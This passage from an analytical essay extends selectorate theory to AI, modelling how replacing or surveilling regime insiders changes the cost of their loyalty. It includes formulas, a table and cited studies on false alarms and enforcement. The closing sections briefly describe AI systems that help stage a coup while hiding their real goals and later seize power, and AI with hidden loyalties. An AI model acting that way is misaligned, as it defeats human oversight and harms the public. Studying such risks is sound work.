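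Almost all the savings come from replacing the last insider. If S stays at a million, going from a thousand insiders to one saves the ruler less than a tenth of one unit, because the last insider has to receive nearly the whole 100 that the thousand used to share. Replacing her saves that entire payment. The fewer insiders a ruler needs, the more each one costs and the more the ruler gains by replacing her.

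Insiders can work this out too. Let the purge risk, ρ, be the chance in each period that the ruler replaces an insider with a machine. If any successor would do the same, a defector has little prospect of a lasting place, and q is near zero. Loyalty then costs 190 if ρ is 0.1, 550 if ρ is 0.5, and the whole budget if the insider is certain to lose her place next period.

Her position is very different if the challenger has no such machines and would still need people. Suppose q is 0.8 under the challenger and ρ is 0.5 under the present ruler. The challenger is then more likely to keep her than the ruler is, so the ruler can't pay her enough to keep her loyal. Automation could put insiders in this position even under a ruler who has never purged anyone. The ruler would be in most danger while still needing insiders who looked likely to be replaced.

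Nobody has observed a ruling group in this situation, and insiders may fail to act because they don't learn of the plan, or because each expects to be among the few who stay. Governments may also adopt AI to improve services or save money, so that no single step looks like a threat. Kulveit and colleagues expect that decision-makers who resist the pressure to use AI will lose out to those who give in. A minister who kept human staff to protect herself might then look worse than a rival who automated, and insiders might compete to install the systems that would make them unnecessary.

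Dropping insiders also becomes less risky for the ruler, because the allies in Svolik's account can threaten to rebel only while they control something the ruler needs.

### What surveillance does to the cost of loyalty

A ruler who can't replace insiders with AI may still be able to use it to watch them. Gunitsky treats these as separate ways AI could help an autocrat, and they affect the cost of loyalty differently. Replacement changes how many insiders there are and how secure their places are, while surveillance makes plots more likely to fail.

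The founders' formula has no term for surveillance, so what follows is an extension of it, and no published result stands behind the numbers. Let d be the chance that a plot fails because the ruler discovers it in time. (The letter had another meaning in the model of how rulers get to know their supporters.) A plotter who fails gets nothing from then on. With private goods only and no purge risk, the value of an insider's place is V = (m/W)/(1 − δ), and she is indifferent when

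V = (1 − d)(R/W + δqV)

The right side is what she would get from a successful plot, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Solving for m gives

m = R(1 − d)(1 − δ)/(1 − (1 − d)δq)

When d = 0, this is the earlier formula. When d = 0.5 and q is near zero, the cost falls from 100 to 50, because the challenger's offer is worth half as much to her.

Surveillance helps the ruler most with insiders who would do well under a successor. When q is 0.8, the same 50% chance of discovery cuts the cost of loyalty from 357 to 78. Surveillance also makes the size of the selectorate, S, less important. For five insiders drawn from only ten candidates, loyalty costs 182 without surveillance and about 65 with it, which is less than a ruler with a million candidates pays without it. So the conclusion that S is the deciding factor holds best for insiders whom the ruler can't watch.

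All this assumes that an insider who stays loyal has nothing to fear. If the surveillance makes her place less safe, the formula needs the purge risk as well, and the top of the fraction becomes R(1 − d)(1 − δ(1 − ρ)). With q near zero, loyalty costs:

| Chance that a plot fails (d) | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 190 | 370 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 95 | 185 | 275 |
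| 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 37 | 55 |

A ruler who catches half of all plots is better off than one with no surveillance only if the risk of dismissal stays below about 11 per cent per period. A ruler who catches nine plots in ten can drop half of the insiders every period and still pay only 55. At that point insiders stay loyal more from fear than for money, and they can be poor and frightened but unable to do anything about it.

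### False alarms

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains why surveillance is likely to raise ρ as well as d. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone risky, and lowering it catches more real opponents but also more innocent people. The paper calls this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. It argues that more data and better engineering won't remove the dilemma, because real threats are rare, people change their behaviour when they know someone is watching, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures.

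They write mainly about the public, but the same arithmetic applies to insiders. If a ruler has 1,000 insiders, five of whom are plotting, a system that flags 90 per cent of plotters and 5 per cent of everyone else will flag four or five plotters and about 50 loyal people. If the ruler dismisses everyone flagged, most of them will have done nothing wrong, and the other insiders will know it.

Suppose a cautious setting catches half of all plots and wrongly removes 2 per cent of loyal insiders each period. With q near zero, loyalty costs the ruler 59. If the ruler lowers the threshold to catch 80 per cent of plots, but now wrongly removes 30 per cent of loyal insiders, the cost of loyalty rises to 74.

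Anastasopoulos and Lian find what they call "threshold whiplash" in China, where the authorities tighten controls around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosen them after a backlash. Their main example is the end of the zero-covid policy in late 2022, when the authorities suddenly eased the rules after nationwide protests and economic strain. Local officials enforced that policy as a public health measure, so it provides little direct evidence about the accuracy of AI. But it suggests how an insider's risk of dismissal could change sharply from one period to the next, which would make any promise of safety hard to believe.

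The ruler does face this dilemma, but a more accurate system makes it less severe because it can catch more plotters while accusing fewer innocent people. The ruler still has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, but setting it high or low does less harm. A ruler with only five insiders can also have every alarm checked carefully before acting on it. But with so few insiders, the system has almost no past plots to learn from, and the insiders probably know more than the public does about how it works.

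In China, according to Gunitsky, a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well. Selectorate theory offers a possible explanation. Autocrats reward their supporters partly by tolerating theft, so a system that reliably detects theft takes away part of their pay. The government also still needed these officials, which gave them some power to object, and they would have less if AI could replace them.

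Nagawa thinks the balance is already moving against officials. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026), she argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians can't fully observe what they want or do. AI tools can now combine records that used to be kept in separate systems, so illiberal leaders can find and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Whether those officials are actually disloyal makes no difference to ρ, because they lose their jobs either way.

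### Who controls the surveillance

The chance of discovery can differ between insiders. An engineer who runs the surveillance may be able to plot with little risk of being caught, so for her d is close to zero. With five insiders, an even chance of catching any of the others and q near zero, the ruler can keep each of the other four loyal for 10 but must pay the engineer 20. If only ten people could do her job, so that she has an even chance of keeping it under a successor, her price rises to 36. Even that may not be enough, because she knows what the others are doing and the ruler has to take her word for it, which puts her in a good position to organise a plot or falsely accuse a colleague.

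The ruler could have a second team watch the first. That would raise d for the first team, but it would also raise W if the ruler came to depend on the second team. An AI system could do the watching without raising W if it reported directly to the ruler, nobody else could alter it, and it had no hidden loyalty. A ruler with no technical knowledge would have to take somebody's word that it had no hidden loyalty.

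A regime must also act on the plots it detects. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, stresses that this still requires coercion, and the people who carry it out can shirk, disobey or defect. If a system detects 90 per cent of plots but the police act on only half of the warnings, d is 0.45 and the cost of loyalty is 55, whereas perfect enforcement would reduce it to 10. If the police commander is the plotter, detection may be worthless. Robots that make the arrests would close this gap between detection and enforcement, so surveillance protects a ruler best when machines have already replaced many of the people the ruler relies on.

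Insiders could use the same technology to monitor the ruler. In Myerson's model, a council protected supporters because each of them could learn whether the leader had cheated another. A shared record showing every insider whom the ruler had paid, how much, and whom the ruler had dismissed would protect them in the same way and lower ρ. The ruler might also gain, since he could pay safer insiders less. But the record would work only while the insiders could still remove the ruler together, and a ruler who expected to replace them soon would have little reason to agree to it.

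### When the ruler needs nobody

If AI replaces every insider, W is zero and the ruler has nobody to pay, so the total cost is zero. The formula is misleading here because its total approaches 100 as W falls. The loyalty condition compares what an insider gains by staying with what she gains by leaving, so it doesn't apply when there are no insiders, and selectorate theory can't be used to predict loyalty.

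The theory's account of public goods also stops applying at this point. Rulers in the model provide them to keep a coalition, so a ruler without a coalition has no political reason to provide any. What everyone else received would depend on what the ruler wanted. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar worry, that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would no longer need its people to prosper.

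Scholars disagree about whether W can fall that far. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi do not expect even artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board, to produce a truly post-human bureaucracy. Forethought thinks fully replacing people is technologically feasible with sufficiently advanced AI, but doesn't expect it to happen overnight. W could be zero even if the bureaucracy stayed full of people, as long as the ruler could lose any of them and stay in power, but a single irreplaceable technician is enough to keep W at one.

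A ruler with no insiders could still fall. A foreign state might attack, an outsider might break into the AI systems, or the ruler might die before settling who controls them next. The systems might also have aims of their own. Forethought considers the possibility that AI helps someone stage a coup while hiding its real goals, then later takes power itself. Neither higher pay nor a large pool of replacements would prevent that.

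Two people might also seize power together as equals, each commanding AI systems that obey nobody else. Neither would then have insiders for the other to win over, and no third person could shift the balance of power by changing sides. Whether the two fight would depend on how likely each thinks they are to win, what the loser could expect, and whether either could disable the other's systems by striking first.
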